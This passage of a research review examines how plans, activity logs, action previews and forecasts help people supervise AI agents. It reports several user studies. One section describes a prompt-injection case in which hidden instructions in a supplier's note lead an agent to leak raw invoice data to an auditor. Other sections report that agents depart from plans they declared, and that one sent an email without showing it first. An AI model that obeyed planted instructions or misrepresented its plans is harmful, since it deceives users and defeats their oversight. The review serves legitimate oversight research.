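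The results for saliency images in that experiment show that extra information can also be harmful. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong, so people were not just guessing. They presumably misunderstood how the network had used a highlighted ghost or pill.

Some researchers have begun to separate these factors. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study that keeps the medium constant by using only written explanations. Participants predict an agent's next move, first without help and then with each of three explanations, and mark any explanation that seems made up.

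*Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) comes closer to comparing reasons with forecasts. It reports an experiment that separately varied a robot's explainability, predictability and legibility (roughly, how easily people can read its intentions). All three affected people's trust in the robot's performance and their acceptance of it. Explainability and legibility also affected moral trust, but predictability did not. The researchers found no interactions between these factors, so there was no sign that explanations mattered less when the robot was predictable. However, these results are again based on ratings, and a robot that behaves predictably is not the same as a display that predicts its behavior.

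An experiment that varied only the source of the messages would be hard to design, because when the robot's planner and a model fitted to its past trips agree, two groups can read identical messages and should behave the same way. The source can matter only when the planner and the model disagree, or when one can add something the other lacks, such as the reason for going left. Researchers would need to include many such moments, and none of the studies in the table did.

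## Plans, activity records and previews in language-model agents

Language-model agents now send emails, edit spreadsheets and buy tickets on people's behalf. Suppose a student asks one to email her professor about a deadline. The agent reads her notes, writes a message and sends it. An interface can show her four things.

| Display | What the student might see | How it could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
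| Plan, before the work starts | "Read the meeting notes, draft an email, send it" | The agent may do something else |
| Record of actions and reasoning, during or after the work | "Opened notes. Wrote draft. Chose a formal tone because …" | The record may be wrong, or too long to read |
| Preview of a pending action | The finished email, with its address and attachment | The problem may lie in an earlier step |
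| Forecast of what the action will cause | "Your professor will be able to read the private comments in the attached file" | The model behind the forecast may be wrong |

The plan and the agent's reasoning are communicated explanations. A preview shows the action the software is about to take, so it involves no forecasting as long as the software then takes exactly that action. Only the forecast of the action's consequences is a model-based prediction, and researchers have hardly tested such forecasts with people who supervise agents.

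### What current agents show

Commercial agents mostly show plans and records. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Manus typically outlines its steps, then shows a live view of its computer and a detailed log with links to intermediate results. Operator, which OpenAI has since built into ChatGPT Agent, had a plainer chat window with a small view of the screen. Both let users take over the computer. The participants, all new to agents, struggled with the sheer amount of communication.

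*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reported that in October 2025 most agents ran from start to finish without stopping to check with users, who inspected only the final result. Coding agents have since moved towards standing permission rules combined with automated review, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes, so many actions can go ahead without anyone seeing them first. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in transparency and user control, especially between the research designs and the products.

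### Editing the plan and supervising the work

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what people do with a plan when they can change it. Its analysis covered 248 online participants, who worked on six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment.

Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed. In one flawed plan, the agent had put the two currency trades the user wanted into a single step, so it would carry out only one.

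One group of participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps. A second could supervise the work by approving each action, giving feedback on it or replacing it with their own choice. A third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could supervise intervened at least once.

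The table shows how often each task ended with the correct result.

| Task | Original plan | Neither | Edited plan | Supervised work | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Weekday alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Return flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
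| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing fixed a few of the currency trades, but it made all three correct plans worse on average, and results for the alarms fell significantly. Supervision clearly helped only with the trip to Japan, where the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. The overall averages did not differ significantly. People who got involved also found the work more demanding and felt less confident.

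Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce the correct outcome. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, trust was about 87% for both flawed and correct plans, calculated from the published figures. Reading a plan evidently didn't help them tell good plans from bad ones, and letting people edit did not significantly improve their judgement on any task. He and colleagues attribute this to the plans looking plausible, since even the flawed ones had a tidy structure and covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

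The study's trust score has a problem, though, because it counts trust in a plan as justified only if the plan is fully correct, whether or not the task ends well. The flawed credit card plan produced the correct result 78% of the time without any help, while the correct plan for Japan did so only 6% of the time. Someone who could spot every flaw in a plan would still have predicted these two results badly. Across the study, about a third of the correct plans led to a wrong result, usually because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action.

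Every group had a plan to judge, so the study can't show whether seeing a plan is better than seeing none. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than today's models. A current agent would fail less often on these tasks, but its wrong plans would probably look at least as convincing.

### Why a plan loses value over a long task

The later steps of a plan depend on results that the agent doesn't have yet. For example, the step "book the cheapest morning flight" doesn't identify a flight until the search results come back. If there are no morning flights, the agent has to do something that isn't in the plan, and every step after that may change.

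*Learning When to Plan* (2025) calls this loss of relevance *plan drift*. It happens faster when the environment is unpredictable and when the planner's model of it is inaccurate. Drift also depends on how detailed the plan is. A broad plan such as "arrange the travel" will probably hold to the end, but it doesn't specify which airline the agent will choose or which card it will charge. A plan with those details can be out of date after the first search.

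Agents also go wrong partway through a task. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tested language models on long tasks with many software tools. In most failures, the model made some progress, then left every workable route to the solution and rarely returned to one. This pattern made up 72.4% of the classified failures for GPT-5.4 and 71.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A user relying on a sound plan from the start would have misunderstood what the agent was doing once it left those routes.

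An interface can keep the plan current by updating it after each step, much as some game-playing agents search again after every move. This keeps the next step accurate, but later steps are still guesses.

Users face the same uncertainty when they change a step themselves. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) gave eight people an early version of a spreadsheet agent that paused at every step. Five were reluctant to make changes because they couldn't predict what would happen to later steps. The finished agent, Pista, reruns the later steps from the edited one and keeps the original version, so the user can compare the two results. This is better than a forecast, but it works only for actions that can be undone, such as editing a spreadsheet, and not for actions like sending an email.

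### Finding errors in an activity record

An activity record shows what an agent has already done, but people still have to find the mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

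In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent gave a wrong answer in ten of the 12 completed attempts. In six attempts it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the record listed three items in a shopping basket that held two, and the participant believed the record.

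Participants also found the full record long and repetitive, so the second study tried three kinds of summary. Its participants had to decide whether the agent's answers to already finished tasks were correct.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers recognised | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
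| Checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each kind of summary came with its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. But participants' comments also suggest why the flowchart did worst, because those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A box labelled "find youth price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or made it up, whereas a list of assumptions can include the guess.

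In the third study, the team linked the checklist to the full record and compared this design with the ordinary record. Each participant judged four answers with each design, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the linked checklist and 35 of 48 with the ordinary record. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

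When people caught an error, they did so faster with the new design, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that confidence rose because green ticks appeared beside requirements that the agent had wrongly marked as met. The study had so few participants that the size of these effects is very uncertain.

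Another new interface, *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), did improve accuracy, but on an easier task. Eight people answered questions about an agent's past activity, such as how it had spent its time and what files it had produced. With AgentGUI they took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing dashboard. People knew from the questions where to look, so the study shows that a well-organised record is quicker to search, but not that people will notice an error no one has asked them about.

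In an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent gave 36 programmers correct code, code with a defect that caused a visible failure, or code with a defect that passed the available checks. The programmers readily identified faulty code when a check failed. They often missed the defects that passed the checks, yet felt highly confident. Sometimes they missed a defect because they had run only generic checks, and sometimes because they had misread evidence of it.

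Showing the record while an agent works may help people understand the agent better. Sabouri and colleagues compared Pista, which explains each step and waits, with a version that makes every change at once and then summarises the changes. The 16 participants gave fuller accounts of what Pista had done, averaging 4.38 relevant points compared with 2.94 for the other version. They completed about the same share of the task, 53% with Pista and 50% without. Pista also let people edit single steps and compare versions, so the better understanding may not have come from the explanations alone.

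### Seeing an action before it happens

Some actions can't be undone, so people need to catch errors before the agent acts. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use files, email and the web. In one task, the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor without showing it to the student first.

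All 20 students named this as a concern, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. On a five-point scale, students rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at an average of 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. Trust averaged 3.10 for the email and at least 3.80 elsewhere. Most students thought the email was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send it once it was written, but still thought a person should have reviewed it first.

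The students were much more relaxed about a task with higher stakes than about the email. In that task, the agent identified the final version of an assignment and checked that nothing was missing, and students could check its answer before handing anything in. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want control when an action is irreversible and other people will see it. However, the two tasks differed in other ways, and students rated the email the least successful of the five results, which may explain some of the lost trust.

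The study shows that students wanted a preview, but none of them saw one, so it does not show that a preview would have helped them catch mistakes. Asking for approval before every action would not be a good solution. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving actions because they are tired of the prompts. The students would probably have been content with a preview of the email and no interruption while the agent searched their files.

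### Forecasting what an action will cause

A preview may make a harmful action look harmless. The student could read every word of her email without realising that the attached file contains private comments, so she needs to know what will happen when she sends it.

Systems that make such forecasts already exist, but mostly for the agent's own use. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) describes a model that predicts the next screen for each action an agent is considering. When the task was to put a password on an Excel workbook, the model simulated several possible clicks and the agent chose "Protect Workbook". *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of a web agent that predicts the page a click on "Purchase" would open and changes its plan if that page shows an unintended charge. *DynaDrive-Bench* (2026) uses a simulator that forecasts further ahead, running up to four plans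 to the end of a day in a virtual city and reporting the resulting lateness and spending for each.

An interface could show the same forecasts to a person. He and colleagues suggest a similar approach in which the agent first simulates the whole task and the user looks at the result before deciding whether to step in. No published study appears to have tested this with users. *Foresee* (2026) tested generated previews of future steps with 24 people, but the participants were painting, playing a game or mixing cocktails themselves, not supervising an agent.

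The closest test is in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an allowed recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

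Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces, made 12 decisions each about whether to approve an agent's action. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action, including file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
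| The same, with the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the first two rows, reviewers approved fewer unsafe actions when they saw exactly what the agent would do, which is some evidence that previews help. Adding the instructions and the log reduced the number again, but the study can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the log.

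Reviewers who saw the statement in the last row read, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass it to the auditor. The statement contained no facts missing from the log. These reviewers approved 29 of 120 unsafe actions, compared with 39 of 120 by those who had only the log. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The benefit is therefore likely but not established.

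The statement is a forecast only of the pending action's immediate effect, which software works out by tracing each file back through the recorded steps. It doesn't predict what the auditor will do with the data or what the agent will do next. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with it and 7 of 30 without it. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

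All the statements in the user study were correct. In a separate test without users, the tracing software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence for the other six. A reviewer who relies on the statement could easily approve one of the seven missed violations. Hossain and colleagues recommend a further study with deliberately wrong statements to measure how often this happens.

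## Trust that matches the agent's reliability

A supervisor who approves everything an agent proposes will approve its mistakes along with its good actions. A good explanation or prediction leads her to accept more of the agent's correct behaviour and reject more of its mistakes. This aim is usually called *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that is high where the agent is reliable and low where it is not.

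Suppose the delivery robot proposes 100 routes, 80 good and 20 bad. A supervisor accepts or rejects each one, with or without the robot's explanations.

| | Good routes accepted | Bad routes accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 of 80 (75%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72 of 100 |
| With explanations | 72 of 80 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 80 of 100 |

The explanations make her more willing to accept both good and bad routes. She makes more right decisions overall because most routes are good, but she stops only 8 bad routes instead of 12. If a bad route can send the robot down a staircase, the harm from accepting four more bad routes may outweigh the benefit of accepting 12 more good ones.

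The overall score also depends on how often the robot is right. If only half of its routes were good and her acceptance rates stayed the same, explanations would lower her score from 67.5% to 65%. A study therefore has to report the two acceptance rates separately.

### Explanations for answers people can't check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured both rates. They gave high-school graduates difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Someone who can solve a problem doesn't need an explanation to judge the answer, so the team chose problems that participants could follow but probably not solve.

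Each of the five groups had 25 people. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. The team fixed the AI's accuracy at 50% because people who trust a nearly perfect AI are usually right, whatever explanation they see.

| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
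| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The last column shows the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

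Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, but by only about four answers in 100. Full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, so it seems to have improved people's judgement a little.

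The team expected arguments on both sides to help for the same reason that conferences ask reviewers for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. A language model can usually argue plausibly for an answer, right or wrong, so a good defence is weak evidence that the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, a list of objections is more likely to include the error.

People who saw two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often and had the lowest false trust. They judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer, but people who read the full reasoning also scored 60.4%. The drop in the share of wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, could easily be due to chance, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers.

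Two-sided arguments may worsen people's judgements when they don't need help. When participants said they already knew the answer to a problem, they judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly without an explanation and 61.5% with arguments on both sides. These figures come from few judgements, but people could plausibly abandon a right answer after reading a fluent objection to it.

People rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it after the AI had answered. They rated the full reasoning the least helpful. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they didn't. Finding an explanation helpful is evidently a poor sign that someone will judge the answer correctly, much as GPT-4's explanations raised confidence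 far more than accuracy in the study described earlier.

One reason may be that people respond more to the existence of an explanation than to its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took explanations as a general sign of the AI's competence and so relied on it too much.

### Explanations that reveal a bad plan

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped people judge whether GPT-4o's plans were correct but did not significantly change their trust in it. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. A conventional planner always produced correct plans, while GPT-4o was right half the time. People judged an average of 1.52 out of two GPT-4o plans correctly without an explanation and 1.76 with one.

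This result is less impressive than it sounds because each explanation included the verdict, such as that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4 to room 1. People therefore read the verdict before judging a plan only when they had explanations. It is more surprising that they still misjudged about one plan in eight. The researchers also produced these explanations by hand, and a language model that could reliably write them could probably have corrected its plans.

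Still, it makes sense that trust did not change, because an explanation that exposes a bad plan helps someone reject that plan but gives her no reason to trust the agent more.

In another part of the study, people could pick a step and have GPT-4o rewrite the plan from there. Their trust afterwards averaged 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for GPT-4o without this option, although the planner was no more accurate. They also judged slightly fewer plans correctly, 1.38 out of two. Neither difference was statistically significant, but Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan is a corrected one. There was a related problem in the study of editable plans described earlier, where people trusted flawed plans about as much as correct ones.

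### What people report and what they do

Some help makes an agent more pleasant to work with but no more effective. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) had 279 people play a game with an AI teammate. Each person walked to a numbered station while the teammate inferred which one and fetched the right tool. Each time the person stepped away from a station, the software multiplied the probability that it was their goal by 0.05, then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. With four equally likely stations, a step away from two of them cuts their probabilities from 25% to about 2% each and raises the other two to about 48% each. The teammate committed to a station once that station's probability passed 95%.

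One group could always see which stations the teammate still considered likely, another could see them by pressing a button, and a third could not see them. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of steps, time taken, workload or satisfaction.

The evidence that the display improved how the collaboration felt comes from people's written comments. In the group without the display, 36% described being confused by the teammate, while 49% of the group that always saw it described deliberately trying to influence the teammate. ChatGPT sorted the comments into themes and one researcher checked the results, so this is much weaker evidence than a difference in ratings would be.

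A person's behaviour can also reveal trust that her ratings miss. *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) measured how willing people were to leave a robot unattended. Sixty people played the video game *Snake* on a laptop while a small robot crossed a large map beside them. They had to press a button if the robot entered certain squares, such as those showing comets. The researchers told half the participants that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares.

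On the first two of three maps, people who had heard the explanation pressed more keys in the game and lost less often, which suggests that they spent less time watching the robot. The difference disappeared by the third map, presumably because everyone had seen how the robot behaved. This evidence is fairly weak, because the differences on individual maps were not significant and the explanation had no effect over the whole experiment. It also had no overall effect on ratings of trust.

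This extra trust may not have been a good thing. The robot entered a forbidden square in two of each person's three runs, so the description of its behaviour was usually wrong. People lost little by believing it because they still noticed the errors quickly. If the errors had been harder to spot, people absorbed in their game might have missed them.

Forecasts can have a similar effect. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) reports that drivers who saw projections of upcoming events did not report more trust than drivers who had less information. But they let their car get closer to a stopped vehicle before taking control, which is sensible only if the car would have stopped.

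### Faith in numbers

A model-based prediction often comes with a number, such as an 87% chance that the robot will turn left, and people may trust numbers even when they don't understand them.

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) asked 96 students on an AI course and 83 people with no AI background to watch videos of three robots and rank them. The robots crossed a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava, and all three made the same moves, with the same successes and failures. One gave reasons in words, one named its next action, and one displayed five unlabelled numbers. The numbers were the robot's estimates of the future reward from each possible action, but participants didn't know this.

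The students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that named its actions, but they ranked it as more intelligent. Such numbers show which action the robot rates highest but not why. Many students nevertheless assumed that the numbers reflected a sound method and would be useful for finding faults.

People without AI training ranked the robot that named its actions above the one with the numbers in every respect except intelligence. On intelligence, they had no clear preference among the three robots. Some thought the numbers were a sign of intelligence because they could not understand them. One wrote that the numbers had a "mystery and aura of higher intelligence".

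The study measured impressions, so it can't show whether anyone would have followed the robot that gave numbers into danger. But it gives designers a reason to be careful with decimals. A display of "87.3%" looks more precise than "about 9 times in 10", even if the predictor behind it is no better, and AI training doesn't seem to keep people from being swayed by the apparent precision.

### Trusting the forecast

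A person looking at a forecast can trust the agent, the predictor, or both. If the forecast on a phone shows a robot going left and the robot goes right, the predictor was wrong, but the robot may have chosen the best route. People don't always judge the two separately. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) found that people disliked displays of an automated vehicle's predictions more than displays of what it had detected or planned. People who disliked a display also thought less of the vehicle's abilities.

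*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) came closest to testing whether people trust a forecast too much. In the study, 155 people tried to get a simulated robot across a mostly hidden map. Craters ended the trip, and debris could throw the robot off course. Participants could drive the robot themselves or let it drive, and could switch at any time.

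Before a trip, software ran the robot's policy 100 times in a simulation of the map and compared the good and bad outcomes. It turned the result into one of five confidence levels, from "very bad" to "very good", and the interface displayed a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." Some participants got these forecasts, while others got levels chosen at random. Everyone also made trips without a forecast.

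Teams failed less often with genuine forecasts than with none, although people also abandoned more trips. Rated trust barely changed. The researchers also measured how much people relied on the robot:

control = (robot's moves − person's moves) / all moves

If the robot made 30 moves and the person made 10, control would be (30 − 10)/40 = 0.5. A value of 1 means the robot drove all the way, and −1 means the person did.

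People let the robot drive much more when the forecast was favourable, and they tended to do so whether the forecast was genuine or random. Genuine forecasts therefore helped people decide when to take over, but people did not reliably detect random ones. Similarly, players in the cooking game gave random arrows middling ratings. Each person in the robot study made only about four trips with forecasts, so they had little time to notice if the forecasts were random.

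A forecast made before the trip can also go out of date. Conlon and colleagues warn that on longer or more complex tasks, an outdated forecast could lead someone to push a robot beyond what it can do.

### What a display should show about its own accuracy

A forecast display could warn people when to doubt it by showing the probability of each forecast. These probabilities are useful only if they are accurate, meaning that the robot makes about 80% of the turns given an 80% chance. People find it hard to judge this accuracy. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of people who worked with an overconfident AI realised that its confidence was too high. The rate of misuse, or relying on the AI when they should not have, was 41% among people who worked with the overconfident AI, compared with 28% when the confidence levels were accurate.

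People can learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence if they find out whether their judgments of the AI were correct. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's guess about which colour of dot was most common, along with its confidence. There were equal numbers of dots of each colour, so people could judge the guess only by learning what the confidence meant. The AI was right half the time, and people found out after each of 50 rounds whether they had judged it correctly.

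| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither too high nor too low | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant probably wrong | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for confidence that was too high or too low about equally well. They had much more trouble with reversed confidence, and 44% of the group that faced it never did much better than guessing.

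Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula for how someone converts the displayed confidence *c* into her own estimate *v* that the AI is right:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is her general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly she responds to the displayed number. The estimated starting averages were *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, so a typical newcomer treats a displayed 50% as about 65%, and 90% as about 89%. After each round, both values change in proportion to the difference between *v* and the outcome. Someone working with an overconfident AI gradually lowers *b* and so discounts its numbers.

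This experiment made learning easy because the confidence levels separated right guesses from wrong ones very clearly and feedback was immediate. People may learn little from experience without feedback. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people to assess an AI's predictions for 15 images of skin lesions, without revealing the correct diagnoses. The participants' trust did not match the AI's performance any more closely as they saw more images.

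Someone who sees a forecast of the delivery robot's next turn can check it within seconds by watching the robot. An interface could help by keeping each forecast on the screen beside the path the robot took. People get far less feedback on forecasts about whole trips or rare accidents, so they need more information about how accurate the predictor has been.

The best test of what to tell people comes from *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), in which 272 participants predicted whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right 80% of the time, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

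| What people saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's suggestion | 79.0% |
| Suggestion, with a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Suggestion, with the AI's confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Suggestion, with the AI's accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI. People could not tell from a single overall figure which suggestions to doubt.

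The team found the AI's accuracy for similar individuals by fitting a decision tree to a record of where the AI had been right and wrong. The tree sorted individuals into groups, and the display showed the share of correct predictions in the relevant group, such as 82.5%. A developer could do the same for the delivery robot by sorting past forecasts by corridor, time of day and number of people nearby.

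These figures can mislead people too. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight wrong suggestions so that four came with a high figure and four with a low one. People who saw either kind of case-by-case figure were less likely than people who saw only the suggestion to follow a wrong suggestion when its figure was low, but more likely to follow one when its figure was high. The accuracy for similar individuals seemed to mislead people slightly less than the AI's own confidence did, but the difference was not significant.

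A vague warning is unlikely to work as well. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged wording made people less likely to accept an AI's answers but no more accurate.

For the robot, a useful display might read "Right 26 of the last 40 times when this corridor was busy." The number of cases matters as well as the percentage. A predictor that was right 9 times out of 10 could have a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 60% to 98%, while 90 out of 100 narrows the range to about 83% to 94%. If the records contain nothing like the current situation, the display should state this instead of showing a percentage, since past behaviour may not be enough to predict what the robot will do.

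The evidence for such a display comes from single predictions about income, not from people supervising an agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question whether reliability measured from an agent's past behaviour would calibrate people's trust better than the agent's stated confidence.

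## Choosing between the two, or combining them

A designer can mostly settle the choice by asking six questions in order, starting with what the user has to do. Nobody has tested these questions as a set, and their support ranges from user studies to reasoning alone.

### Does the user need a reason or a forecast?

Someone sharing a corridor with the delivery robot needs a forecast of where it will be in five seconds. But a person who has to repair, approve or overrule the robot needs a reason for its behaviour, because the right response depends on the cause. If the robot has stopped, it may need charging, or there may be a trolley to move out of its way. The forecast could be the same in both cases, that the robot will stay put for ten minutes, so it wouldn't be enough to choose the right fix.

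User studies support each half of this advice separately. Forecasts helped players in the cooking game, and explanations have helped people find the causes of failures in two of the systems described below. The choice between forecasts and explanations still rests partly on reasoning rather than study results.

Information that helps predict an agent's moves may not help identify its strategy. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* tested GPT-4, rather than people, on simulated rescue agents that walked a fixed route and ignored the victims. Given samples of the agents' past moves, GPT-4 predicted the next move 65% of the time but identified the strategy only 5% of the time. Given rules from a simple model of the agents, it identified the strategy 80% of the time but predicted only 40% of the moves.

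### Does the agent have a readable plan that it follows?

If the agent reliably follows a plan, the designer should show that plan even to a user who only wants a forecast. This avoids the work of training a predictor. Access to plans also greatly improved a predictor's accuracy in the box-pushing game described earlier. But a language model may not follow the plan it writes.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans for web, programming and household tasks. Each model then carried out the tasks, choosing one action at a time with its plan in view. A run counted as following the plan if it completed every checkable step in the stated order, even if it took other actions in between. Between 12% and 68% of runs followed the plan, depending on the model and the tasks.

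Longer plans were much less reliable. On one set of web tasks, Qwen3.6 followed 59% of its plans with four or five steps, but only 5% of those with more than ten. One skipped step makes the whole run count as a failure, so a user who relies on the plan only for the next step would do better than these figures suggest.

Software can also make the agent follow its plan. When Oota and colleagues used programs that enforced the plan's structure, success on household tasks rose from 48% to 92%. Some of this gain may have come from extra attempts. The best method for those tasks carried out several plans and kept the most promising result, which a robot in a real corridor can't do.

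For plans that come from the developer, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, offer a way to measure how closely an agent complies. They examined 21,120 runs of coding agents, most with instructions to find the faulty code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix, or with variations on that plan. Their score is

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run, and order is the share that appear in the right sequence. Fidelity falls below 1 if the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan. Suppose the plan has four phases, and an agent finds the code, fixes it and stops. Coverage and order are both 2/4 and fidelity is 1, so compliance, the cube root of their product, is 0.25^(1/3) ≈ 0.63. That seems high for an agent that skipped half the plan, so a designer should look at the three parts separately.

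The models departed from the plan in different ways. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, while Devstral-small followed the plan's order but added work that wasn't in it. Compliance was 13% lower on a harder set of problems, and repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations. Neither study involved users, but both suggest a way for any developer to check plans before displaying them, by comparing the agent's past plans with what it then did.

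### Are there enough records or a good simulator?

The main user study behind this step used a cooking game, in which forecasts learned from recorded play helped people even though many of the forecasts were wrong. But the records have to cover the situations the user will face. If the robot has rarely encountered a broken lift, its own account of what it will do there is probably a better guide than a predictor's forecast.

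A developer with a simulator should test it over the number of steps the user needs. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. On a longer task, an agent that planned with either of the two most accurate versions did worse than one that moved at random. The versions also differed in how much context they used, so accuracy may not explain the result, but choosing the version with the lowest one-step error would still have meant choosing the worst of the three for that task.

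### How far ahead must the forecast reach?

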